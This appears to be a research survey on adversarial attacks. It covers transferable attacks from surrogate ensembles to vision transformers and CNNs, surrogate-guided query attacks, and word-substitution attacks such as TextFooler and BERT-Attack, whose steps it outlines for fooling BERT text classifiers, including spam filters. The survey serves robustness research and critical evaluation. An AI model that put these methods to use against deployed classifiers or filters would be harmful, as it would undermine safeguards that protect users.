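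In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random frequency changes to an attack that already used momentum and several surrogate models. The success rate for making a Swin transformer classify images as cars rose from 44% to 65%, and the rate for ConvNeXt rose from 52% to 58%.

### Ensembles and the scaling study

With T surrogates f₁, …, f_T and weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the basic ensemble attack steps along

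sign(Σᵢ wᵢ ∇L(fᵢ(xₜ), y)).

A calculation shows why averaging gradients over several surrogate models helps, and why the gains diminish. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share and a private part three times as long, and the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The gradient of one surrogate then has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the victim's gradient. Averaging the gradients of T surrogates divides the length of the private part by √T, which raises the cosine to 0.25 for 16 surrogates and 0.30 for 64. The cosine cannot exceed 0.32, because the victim's gradient has a private part too.

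Liu and colleagues measured the effect with up to 64 public classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers. The victims were seven other models from the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt families. The attacks were targeted, used 100 images and five target classes, and had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The success rate roughly followed

success = α log T + C,

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. Liu and colleagues report that, for a given target class, α depends on the victim's architecture, while C also varies with the attack's settings. The mean squared errors of the fits imply typical errors of about five or six percentage points. Small ensembles varied more, because the result depended heavily on which models they contained.

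The line cannot continue past 100% success. If one surrogate gave 20% success and 64 gave 80%, each doubling would add ten points, and the formula would reach 100% at 256 surrogates. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 because success otherwise levelled off near 100% too early to fit a line. They did not test ensembles of more than 64 classifiers.

Their theorem only partly supports the formula. It assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from the same population of models as the victims. Under that assumption, the loss approaches its best achievable value with an error proportional to 1/T, so it levels off, whereas a logarithmic line keeps rising. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that public models trained on ImageNet aren't independent. Since both surrogates and victims came from that pool, the fitted slope may not hold for a victim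 trained on private data for another task. Images built on the classifiers also succeeded more often against three open vision-language models as T grew, but the slopes varied widely and success was lower than on classifiers. The method also works with CLIP image encoders, by moving the picture's vector towards the vector of a target picture.

Attack success also depends on how the attacker combines the surrogates' gradients. With up to 30 surrogates, the plain average shrank towards zero because the models' gradients pointed in different directions. The attack takes sign-based steps, so a small gradient does not shorten them, but the remaining direction may reflect little that the models share. Success with plain averaging and momentum still rose with T but fell short of the logarithmic trend. Success followed that trend with methods that reduce disagreement between the gradients, such as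 the Common Weakness attack (CWA), which searches for perturbations where the surrogates' losses are flat and their best solutions lie close together.

### Transformer surrogates

When the surrogate is a vision transformer, the perturbation can overfit in two additional ways. It can adapt to the boundaries of the surrogate's patches, while a victim with different patches or sliding filters combines different pixels. It can also exploit the surrogate's particular attention weights, for example by drawing attention to a patch that another model would ignore.

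Pay No Attention (PNA), by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), addresses the attention weights. An attention layer computes Z = AV, where V contains a vector for each token and A contains the attention weights. A small change to the image changes the output by

dZ = A·dV + dA·V.

The term A·dV is the effect of changing the tokens' content while attention stays fixed, and dA·V is the effect of redirecting attention. PNA ignores dA·V when it computes the gradient, so the attack has to change the content. The same researchers pair PNA with PatchOut, which updates only a random subset of patches at each step so that the perturbation relies less on any one combination of patches.

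In 2023, Zhang, Huang and colleagues introduced Token Gradient Regularisation (TGR), which removes the most extreme token gradients in each block of the surrogate and scales down the rest. A few tokens can have extreme gradients that strongly influence the update but often reflect peculiarities of the surrogate. Both PNA and TGR replace the surrogate's exact gradient with a direction that other models are more likely to share, which would be a poor choice in a white-box attack.

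*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) modifies the surrogate models used to build the attack. It makes three randomised versions of each of four transformers. One drops some attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), another rescales attention scores, and the third mixes features between positions. An automatic search sets the amount of randomness by testing how well attacks on the modified model transfer to the other three surrogates, so the search needs no queries to the victim model.

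The attack also gives more weight to surrogates with smaller losses. The weight of surrogate i is proportional to (L_max/Lᵢ)^b, where Lᵢ is that surrogate's current loss, L_max is the largest loss in the ensemble and b is a positive constant. Under plain averaging, a surrogate with a large loss dominated the update, and the attack fooled that model on nearly every image but fooled two of the others on fewer than 80% of images. Finally, the attack uses a larger step size.

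The table averages the success rates on individual victims for untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each cell gives the average rate on seven transformers, then on seven convolutional networks. SMER is an earlier ensemble attack that adjusts the weights during the search.

| Base attack | Plain averaging | SMER | ViT-EnsembleAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, no additions | 56.0% / 30.2% | 87.8% / 53.7% | 97.0% / 79.5% |
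| Momentum | 72.3% / 57.9% | 97.4% / 81.0% | 98.9% / 90.2% |
| Random resizing | 74.7% / 58.3% | 97.6% / 86.8% | 99.8% / 97.2% |
| Small shifts | 63.5% / 36.7% | 90.3% / 62.8% | 98.4% / 87.3% |

Momentum and resizing each nearly doubled the success of plain averaging against convolutional networks. ViT-EnsembleAttack improved on SMER mainly against convolutional networks, because SMER already fooled most of the transformers. After its one-time tuning, ViT-EnsembleAttack took about seven times as long as plain averaging and about a third as long as SMER.

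The averages exclude two victim models whose results are doubtful. The first is an adversarially trained transformer, which every method appears to have fooled on about 98% of images. Even plain averaging reached that rate, though it did far worse on ordinary transformers, so a fault in the setup is a more likely explanation than transfer. The second is a hybrid model whose published figures equal the average of the seven convolutional networks in all 20 rows, so they appear to be a mislabelled column of averages.

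Some of the gain over plain averaging also came simply from taking larger steps. The plain baseline had not finished optimising on its own surrogates, so it understates what ordinary ensembles can do. Larger steps alone raised average success on the transformers from 70.5% to 87.1%, and modified surrogates alone raised it to 93.4%. These averages include the doubtful hardened model.

### Using a surrogate to guide queries

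If the victim answers queries, a hybrid attack can take its search directions from the surrogate and test them on the victim.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, introduced output diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a vector w, and computes the direction

v = ∇ₓ(w·f(x))/‖∇ₓ(w·f(x))‖,

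where f(x) now contains the surrogate's class scores. Random noise in the pixels barely changes those scores, while v changes a random combination of them as efficiently as possible. With 1,000 classes, all such directions at a given image lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions instead of 150,528.

Tashiro and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with SimBA, replacing its fixed directions with ODS directions from four surrogate models. This cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. ODS also helped when the attacker could see only the predicted label. After 10,000 queries, Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 distortion was 4.30 without ODS and 0.57 with it, while HopSkipJump's was 1.79. Even when the surrogates were trained on 100 classes unrelated to the test images, ODS reduced Boundary Attack's distortion to 0.98. However, with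 an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, an untargeted attack guided by ODS averaged 78 queries, compared with 60 for Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) use the surrogate more directly. Their attack, GFCS, tests steps as SimBA does but takes each direction from the surrogate's loss gradient. If no surrogate's gradient helps, it tries random ODS directions until one helps, then returns to the gradients.

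With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, GFCS needed a median of 4 queries on ResNet-50, 6 on VGG-16 and 18 on Inception-v3, and succeeded on at least 98.6% of images. Without the ODS fallback, success fell to 76%, 59% and 38%. Gradient transfer therefore makes the typical attack fast, but GFCS needs the fallback for many of the remaining images. With four surrogates, GFCS succeeded on 80% to 99% of images even without the fallback.

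These query counts depend on a generous ℓ2 budget of about 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image, or a typical change of eight steps per value, so they are not comparable with the earlier Square Attack results at a budget of 5. All the victim and surrogate models were convolutional networks, so the results don't show how well such guidance works on a transformer.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests transformers with attacks that see only the victim's predicted label. These attacks extend Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction θ that minimises the distance D(θ) to the decision boundary. The attacker finds a surrogate model's boundary along θ and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there, which is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's D. This gives a suggested direction, called a prior, without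 querying the victim.

Prior-Sign-OPT adds the prior to Sign-OPT's random vectors and gives it the same weight as each of them. Prior-OPT spends extra queries to measure how much D changes along the prior and along the combined random vectors, then weights both accordingly. If the prior has cosine r with the true gradient, Prior-OPT's estimate from q directions in d dimensions has a mean squared cosine of about

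r² + (1 − r²) · 2q/(πd).

For r = 0.1, q = 200 and d = 150,528, this gives a typical cosine of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.03 for Sign-OPT. In theory, a single prior improves on Sign-OPT's estimate when r exceeds about 0.002, although each estimate requires slightly more queries.

The table shows the mean ℓ2 distortion in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. GC ViT is another vision transformer, and ConViT is a transformer with some convolution-like behaviour. Each set of five surrogates contains ResNet-50 and four transformers or hybrids.

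| Victim model | Attack and surrogates | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Sign-OPT, none | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT, none | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Swin | Sign-OPT, none | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
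| Swin | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Swin | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 18.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Swin | Prior-OPT, five surrogates | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | Sign-OPT, none | 35.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| GC ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| GC ViT | Prior-OPT, five surrogates | 10.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

A ResNet-50 surrogate cut the distortion on ResNet-101 by more than half but helped much less on the transformers, and on ViT the final distortion was slightly higher than with no surrogate. Adding ConViT as a surrogate made a large difference. The type of surrogate seems to matter more than the number, because a second convolutional surrogate reduced the distortion on ResNet-101 only from 2.8 to 2.5 after 5,000 queries. With five surrogates, Prior-OPT reached about the same distortion on Swin after 2,000 queries as Sign-OPT did after 8,000.

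Other attacks outperform Prior-OPT at some query limits. After 1,000 queries on ViT, SQBA, an earlier surrogate-guided attack, reached a distortion of 12.9 using ConViT alone, compared with 26.5 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates. In targeted attacks on ViT, the distortion after 20,000 queries was 12.7 for Prior-OPT with the same two surrogates, 8.3 for Sign-OPT and 7.5 for Prior-Sign-OPT. Targeted attacks are difficult partly because a direction that leads to the target class in the victim may never reach that class in the surrogate, in which case Ma and colleagues have to compute the prior for a different class.

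## Transfer measured between architectures

To measure transfer, researchers build adversarial images on each of several models and test every set on all the others. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) did this for 18 ImageNet models, which gave 306 source-target pairs, before vision transformers existed. An iterative attack almost always transferred between networks of different depth within the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families, but it often did much worse on other families. Transfer also depended on direction. Images built on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but images built on Inception-v2 did poorly against VGG.

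### How to read a transfer matrix

The first large matrix to include vision transformers comes from Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. For surrogate i and victim j, they define the transfer rate as

t(i, j) = (number of images built on i that j misclassifies) / m,

where m is the number of original images, all of which both models classify correctly. They used 1,000 images per pair and an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255 on ImageNet. For each pair they ran three attacks (FGSM, PGD and an iterative attack with momentum) and kept the highest rate.

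The table shows part of their ImageNet matrix, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. BiT-50 is a convolutional network from the Big Transfer project with a ResNet-50 design. Like the ViTs, it was pretrained on a much larger image collection.

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
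| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Each column compares surrogates against one victim, and each row compares victims attacked from one surrogate. The two entries for a single pair of models differ in both surrogate and victim, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. Attacks from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded on 23.8%, either because the ViT is a better surrogate or because it is harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the better surrogate against BiT-50 (55.3% versus 40.8%), which suggests that the gap is at least partly due to the ViT being harder to fool.

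Transfer within the plain ViTs and within the ResNets was 87% to 91%, while transfer between the two families was 19% to 44%. Architecture only partly explains these rates, since BiT-50 and ResNet-50 share a basic design, yet images built on BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. Input resolution also mattered. Images built on a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512 by 512 inputs fooled ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time, hardly more often than images built on ResNet-152 did.

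Mahmood and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using half the budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on plain ViTs fooled ResNets 16% of the time on average, and those made on ResNets fooled plain ViTs 7% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 11% from ViTs to ResNets and 20% from ResNets to ViTs. Transfer between the families was low on all three datasets, but the direction with more transfer varied.

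### Combining both families as a defence

If few images fool both families, a service could defend itself by running one model of each kind and choosing between them at random for each input. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a large ViT and a large BiT network. Their best attack designed for the ViT alone always fooled that model, but it fooled the BiT network on only 26.3% of ImageNet images. Against random selection, that attack would succeed on (100 + 26.3)/2 ≈ 63% of attempts.

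This calculation assumes that the attacker optimises against only one of the two models. With white-box access, an attacker can optimise against both at once. Mahmood and colleagues did so with the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which moves the image along the sign of

α₁∇L_BiT + α₂(φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT).

The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two models' contributions. The map φ estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the output by multiplying the ViT's attention weights through all its layers, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. SAGA succeeded on 74.0% of images from CIFAR-10, 84.4% from CIFAR-100 and 91.8% from ImageNet, so the defence failed against white-box attackers.

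The pair did much better against black-box attacks, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Against RayS, the label-only attack, with 10,000 queries per image, the pair was more accurate than a single model by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. In a second attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data, labelled it by querying the defence and trained a surrogate model on those labels. The pair classified 57% of the altered images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model.

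These gains probably overstate the protection. RayS assumes that an image always gets the same label. Random selection breaks this assumption, so some of the improvement may come from disrupting RayS's binary search. An attacker who suspected a random choice could repeat each query and keep only the changes that fool the system every time. They could also build images on surrogates from both families. The transformer ensembles described in the previous section fooled convolutional networks on 80% to 97% of images, even though they included no convolutional surrogate.

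A later proposal, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), applies the idea to models that already have their own defences. In one case, only 0.8% of the images that defeated one CIFAR-10 defence also fooled a hardened vision transformer. The paper treats the random choice among defences as a game between attacker and defender. Its starting point has the same weakness as the earlier calculation, since results for images tuned to one defence are little guide to results for images tuned to several.

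### Stronger attacks under one protocol

Low transfer between families could be due to the models themselves or to the limitations of the attacks from 2021. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* helps distinguish these explanations by running more than a hundred attacks under common settings. Untargeted attacks take ten steps, and most use ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The victim models with standard training are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), some of which borrow features from convolutional networks.

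The table averages the published success rates within each family and excludes the surrogate. MEF searches for regions where the surrogate's loss stays high under small changes to the image. OPS averages gradients over many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. TGR is the token-gradient method for transformer surrogates.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
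|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, no additions | ResNet-50 | 29% | 12% |
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 50% | 23% |
| Random resizing with momentum | ResNet-50 | 65% | 41% |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 94% | 82% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 99% | 95% |
| TGR | ViT | 69% | 69% |

With momentum alone, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional networks about twice as often as the transformers. With OPS, the difference shrank to four percentage points, and even the plain ViT, the hardest of the four transformers to fool, misclassified 90.6% of the images. Much of the difference between the two families therefore came from the attacks. Stronger attacks require more computation. The protocol fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed at each step, and the benchmark recommends that future papers report how much computation their attacks use.

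Several published rankings did not hold when the attacks were tested under common settings. Variance tuning, a 2021 method that corrects each gradient using nearby points, averaged 52.7% over all 13 models and defences. The later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, and AI-FGTM was also below plain momentum (38.3%). Among attacks that transform the image, an early method that combines several resizing factors averaged 68.1%, ahead of the later Admix (56.6%) and PAM (55.8%). The benchmark attributes such reversals to papers omitting strong earlier methods from their comparisons.

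The ensemble results also seem to conflict with those in the previous section, where SMER and CWA clearly beat plain averaging. With the benchmark's four convolutional surrogates, plain averaging fooled the transformers on 54% of images, SMER on 55% and CWA on 40%. The benchmark's written summary describes equal weighting as inferior, but only one of the four methods that reweight or adjust the surrogates' gradients had a higher overall average than plain averaging, by 0.3 points. The advantage of these methods seems to depend heavily on the surrogates and the number of steps.

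Even under a fair protocol, the ranking of attacks depends on the victim. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 attacks on 18 victims, including transformers and less common designs such as spiking networks. Two of the attacks were LinBP, which ignores some of the surrogate's nonlinear steps when it computes the gradient, and SGM, which favours the gradient through skip connections. LinBP did better on VGG-16 (91.5% against 85.4%), but SGM did better on ViT-B/16 (13.4% against 9.5%). The 2026 benchmark shows the same reversal between VGG-16 and Swin, so it is unlikely to be due to one particular set of images. A paper that tests only convolutional victims can therefore recommend the wrong attack for transformers.

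### Surrogates trained on adversarial images

The matrices above mostly use ordinarily trained surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* varied the training as well as the architecture. It used four small surrogate architectures (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger victims (seven convolutional networks and ViT-B/16), each in an ordinary and a hardened version. Each surrogate was used to generate 2,000 adversarial ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the original image.

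The table gives the victims' remaining accuracy, averaged from the results for individual pairs, so a lower number means better transfer.

| Surrogate → victim | Ordinary victim, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary victim, hardened surrogate | Hardened victim, ordinary surrogate | Hardened victim, hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
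| Convolutional → ViT | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| ViT → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| ViT → ViT | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Hardened surrogates did better in all four directions when results were averaged over both kinds of victim. Among the separate averages, the one exception is ViT-Tiny attacking an ordinary ViT-B/16, where hardening the surrogate weakened the attack. These two models probably share so many features that the ordinary surrogate is already a close copy of its victim. The last row covers only one surrogate and one victim architecture, so it deserves less weight than the first, which averages 21 pairs.

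The largest effect appears when both models are hardened. The researchers explain this using maps that show which pixels influence each model's decision. In a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary DenseNet121 relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the hardened version relied on the head, body and legs. If hardened models all depend on such object-level features, a perturbation that disrupts those features in one model should fool the others. The maps illustrate this explanation with a few examples but do not test it.

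The result also fits the earlier finding that mild adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate. The researchers adversarially trained their models with perturbations of 2/255 and attacked them with perturbations eight times as large. The low accuracy in the last column therefore shows how well the images transfer at a large budget, but it is little evidence of the victims' robustness at the budget used in their training.

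### High rates on medical images

Two recent studies report transfer to transformers above 90%, but neither figure can be compared with the matrices above. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested seven attacks on skin, tissue, retina and chest X-ray images. They measured transfer only within families, among three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin) and among four convolutional networks. Attack success rates were 91.1% to 93.4% between different transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks. They conclude that an attacker with access to one medical transformer can reliably fool others.

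The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. The researchers used only models trained on ImageNet photographs and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. They counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report accuracy on unaltered images. Three of the datasets have seven, nine and five classes, so random guessing would be wrong on about 86%, 89% and 80% of their images without any attack.

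The effect of the perturbation budget also suggests that most of the errors were there before the attack. When the budget grew 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, average transfer stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% among the transformers and rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% among the convolutional networks. Pre-existing errors are a simpler explanation for this than Curl and colleagues' conclusion that attack success is independent of perturbation size. Their strongest black-box result, 92.3% for an ensemble attack, is also questionable because the ensemble combined gradients from all the surrogates in a family, apparently including the victim.

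### Visible patches

A patch attack replaces part of the picture with a conspicuous pattern, which the attacker could print on clothing. It limits the area covered but not the change to each pixel. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch method designed for convolutional person detectors to four ViT-B/16 models they had fine-tuned to decide whether a picture shows a person. The patch started at 128 by 128 pixels, about a third of a 224 by 224 image, and varied between 30% and 60% of the image size during testing.

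The table shows how often each model missed the person.

| Pretraining of the ViT-B/16 | People missed with patch |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 65.17% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they appear to have optimised a separate patch for each victim. Only the method carried over, and the attacker needed white-box access to each transformer. The study also doesn't compare the patches with random or plain grey ones of the same size. A patch that large may hide the person, so occlusion alone could explain some of the misses. The differences between the models are large enough to suggest that pretraining matters, but with only one model for each type, the study can't show which part of the pretraining is responsible.

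### Which direction transfers better

The most useful comparison is between matrices that contain the same pair of models. The table shows transfer between ResNet-50 and a ViT (ViT-B/16 in the first two studies). All attacks are untargeted, with a perturbation budget of about 16/255.

| Measured by | Attack | ResNet-50 → ViT | ViT → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | best of three | 23.8% | 44.0% |
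| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 2.3% | 10.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | momentum | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | random resizing | 7.1% | 36.7% |
| *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* | momentum | 14.5% | not tested |

The rates from ResNet-50 to the ViT differ tenfold, although the budget and the named architectures are nearly the same. Part of the difference comes from the attacks. Taking the best of three raises the rate, and single-step and momentum attacks often transfer better than plain PGD. The images counted also differ. Yu and colleagues used only images that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly, and counted transfer only among those that fooled the surrogate after the attack. The 2026 benchmark counts every altered image that the victim misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack. This probably explains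 some of the difference between 6.2% and 14.5% for the momentum attack.

The name "ResNet-50" can also refer to different networks, because the library torchvision now offers weights trained with stronger augmentation, which are harder to fool than the older ones. Some studies test images with fractional pixel values, while others first save them as ordinary files, which rounds the perturbation. All these rates are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, fooled the benchmark's ViT on 54.3% of images in this setting, but on only 4.4% when the attack had to produce a chosen label, even with 30 times as many steps.

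Despite these differences, the studies mostly agree that, among ordinarily trained ImageNet models, adversarial images built on a ViT fool convolutional networks more often than images built on convolutional networks fool ViTs. Yu and colleagues found this with all six attacks they ran on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and Shao and colleagues found it in their single-step transfer test. In the 2026 benchmark, 13 methods that modify the standard ResNet-50 surrogate had a median success rate of 26% on the ViT, while nine that modify the standard ViT had a median of 52% on ResNet-50. The two sets of methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

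The ordinary models in *Defense That Attacks* follow the same pattern when losses are measured relative to clean accuracy. Images built on ViT-Tiny cut the convolutional networks' accuracy from 77.5% to 41.1%, a relative loss of 47%, while images built on convolutional networks cut ViT-B/16's from 83.8% to 52.4%, a loss of 37%. The order reversed between hardened models, where the ViT surrogate removed 63% of the convolutional networks' accuracy and the convolutional surrogates removed 72% of the ViT's.

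The usual direction also depends on which transformer the attacker uses as a surrogate. With random resizing, images built on ViT-B/16 fooled an average of 9.4 of Yu and colleagues' 18 victim models, compared with 7.0 for ResNet-50 and 5.5 for Swin-B. Only 5.6% of the images built on ViT-B/16, the best surrogate, fooled all 18 models, compared with 0.7% of those built on ResNet-50.

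## Query experiments on language and vision-language models

Query attacks on images make a small change and measure its effect. This finite-difference method does not work on text, because an attacker can only replace, add or delete whole tokens. The search space is also huge. If each word in a 20-word review can be kept or be replaced by one of 50 alternatives, there are 51²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible versions. Attackers therefore usually change one word at a time and keep the best result.

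A substitution can also change the correct answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in a Shakespeare sonnet. This one-word edit changes the line's meaning, so if a classifier's output also changes, the new output may be right. Attacks on text classifiers therefore need rules about meaning and grammar in place of the perturbation budget ε.

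### Replacing words in text classifiers

Early word-substitution attacks targeted older kinds of neural network. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses score feedback and was one of the first such attacks to fool BERT. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune to classify text.

1. Delete each word in turn and query the classifier. The more the correct class's score falls, the more important the word.
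2. Take the most important word, ignoring function words such as "the", and find up to 50 words with similar meanings.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by a separate text encoder.
4. Query the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the predicted class, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most and move on to the next word.

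In one negative film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A recurrent network, an older type of language model, then classified the review as positive.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym list with a second copy of BERT. BERT is pretrained to fill in missing words, so it can suggest replacements that fit the context. The attack leaves the original word in place when generating suggestions, because if the word were hidden, "dog" would fit "I like the …" as well as "cat". BERT can still suggest antonyms, so the attack filters them out with a dictionary when the target is a sentiment classifier.

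The table shows their results for fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Each attack's cell gives the accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% / 22.0% / 357 | 10.6% / 15.4% / 213 |
| Yelp reviews | 157 words | 95.6% | 6.6% / 12.8% / 743 | 5.1% / 4.1% / 273 |
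| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% / 6.1% / 1,134 | 11.4% / 4.4% / 454 |
| Fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% / 11.7% / 4,403 | 15.5% / 1.1% / 1,558 |

BERT-Attack reduced accuracy slightly further than TextFooler did and used 40% to 65% fewer queries. Both attacks depend on the scores. On a set of short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with an average of 166 queries. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The altered texts were also fairly specific to the model under attack, since two other classifiers still correctly labeled about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

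### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 film reviews altered by TextFooler. Their labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time, and they rated the two versions 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two long texts similar if they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed, so they asked judges directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 out of 5, close to "not sure". In one review, the attack had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". In half of TextFooler's altered texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

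Morris and colleagues then raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required nearly identical sentence vectors and rejected new grammatical errors. Under these stricter rules, judges agreed on average that the meaning survived, but the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded exposed real classifier errors. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

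Different rules also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an earlier genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of altered texts, but this apparent advantage came from looser rules. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1%), though it used over 40 times as many queries.

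*BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate individual word substitutions. Raters who saw the surrounding text at least somewhat agreed that 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 7% of BERT-Attack's preserved the meaning. If each substitution independently has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, a text with three substitutions has a chance of 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues applied this calculation to the number of words each attack changed, and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods do not preserve meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) also found frequent grammatical errors and changes of meaning.

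The estimate counts a text as invalid if even one substitution fails, so it does not mean that 96% to 99% of the classifier's new answers were correct. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative, and the 92% agreement on labels suggests that this happens often. A spammer may also be satisfied with a clumsy message that gets past a filter and still works. These attacks therefore show that classifiers depend heavily on particular words, but their success rates greatly overstate how often a faithful paraphrase would fool a classifier.

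More recent attacks use language models to rewrite the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does this against classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Other work, such as *LBA* (2026), continues to reduce the number of queries needed by attackers who see only labels.

### Whether larger language models are more robust

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on four. Their attacks add tokens to the end of a text, and they count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original text correctly.

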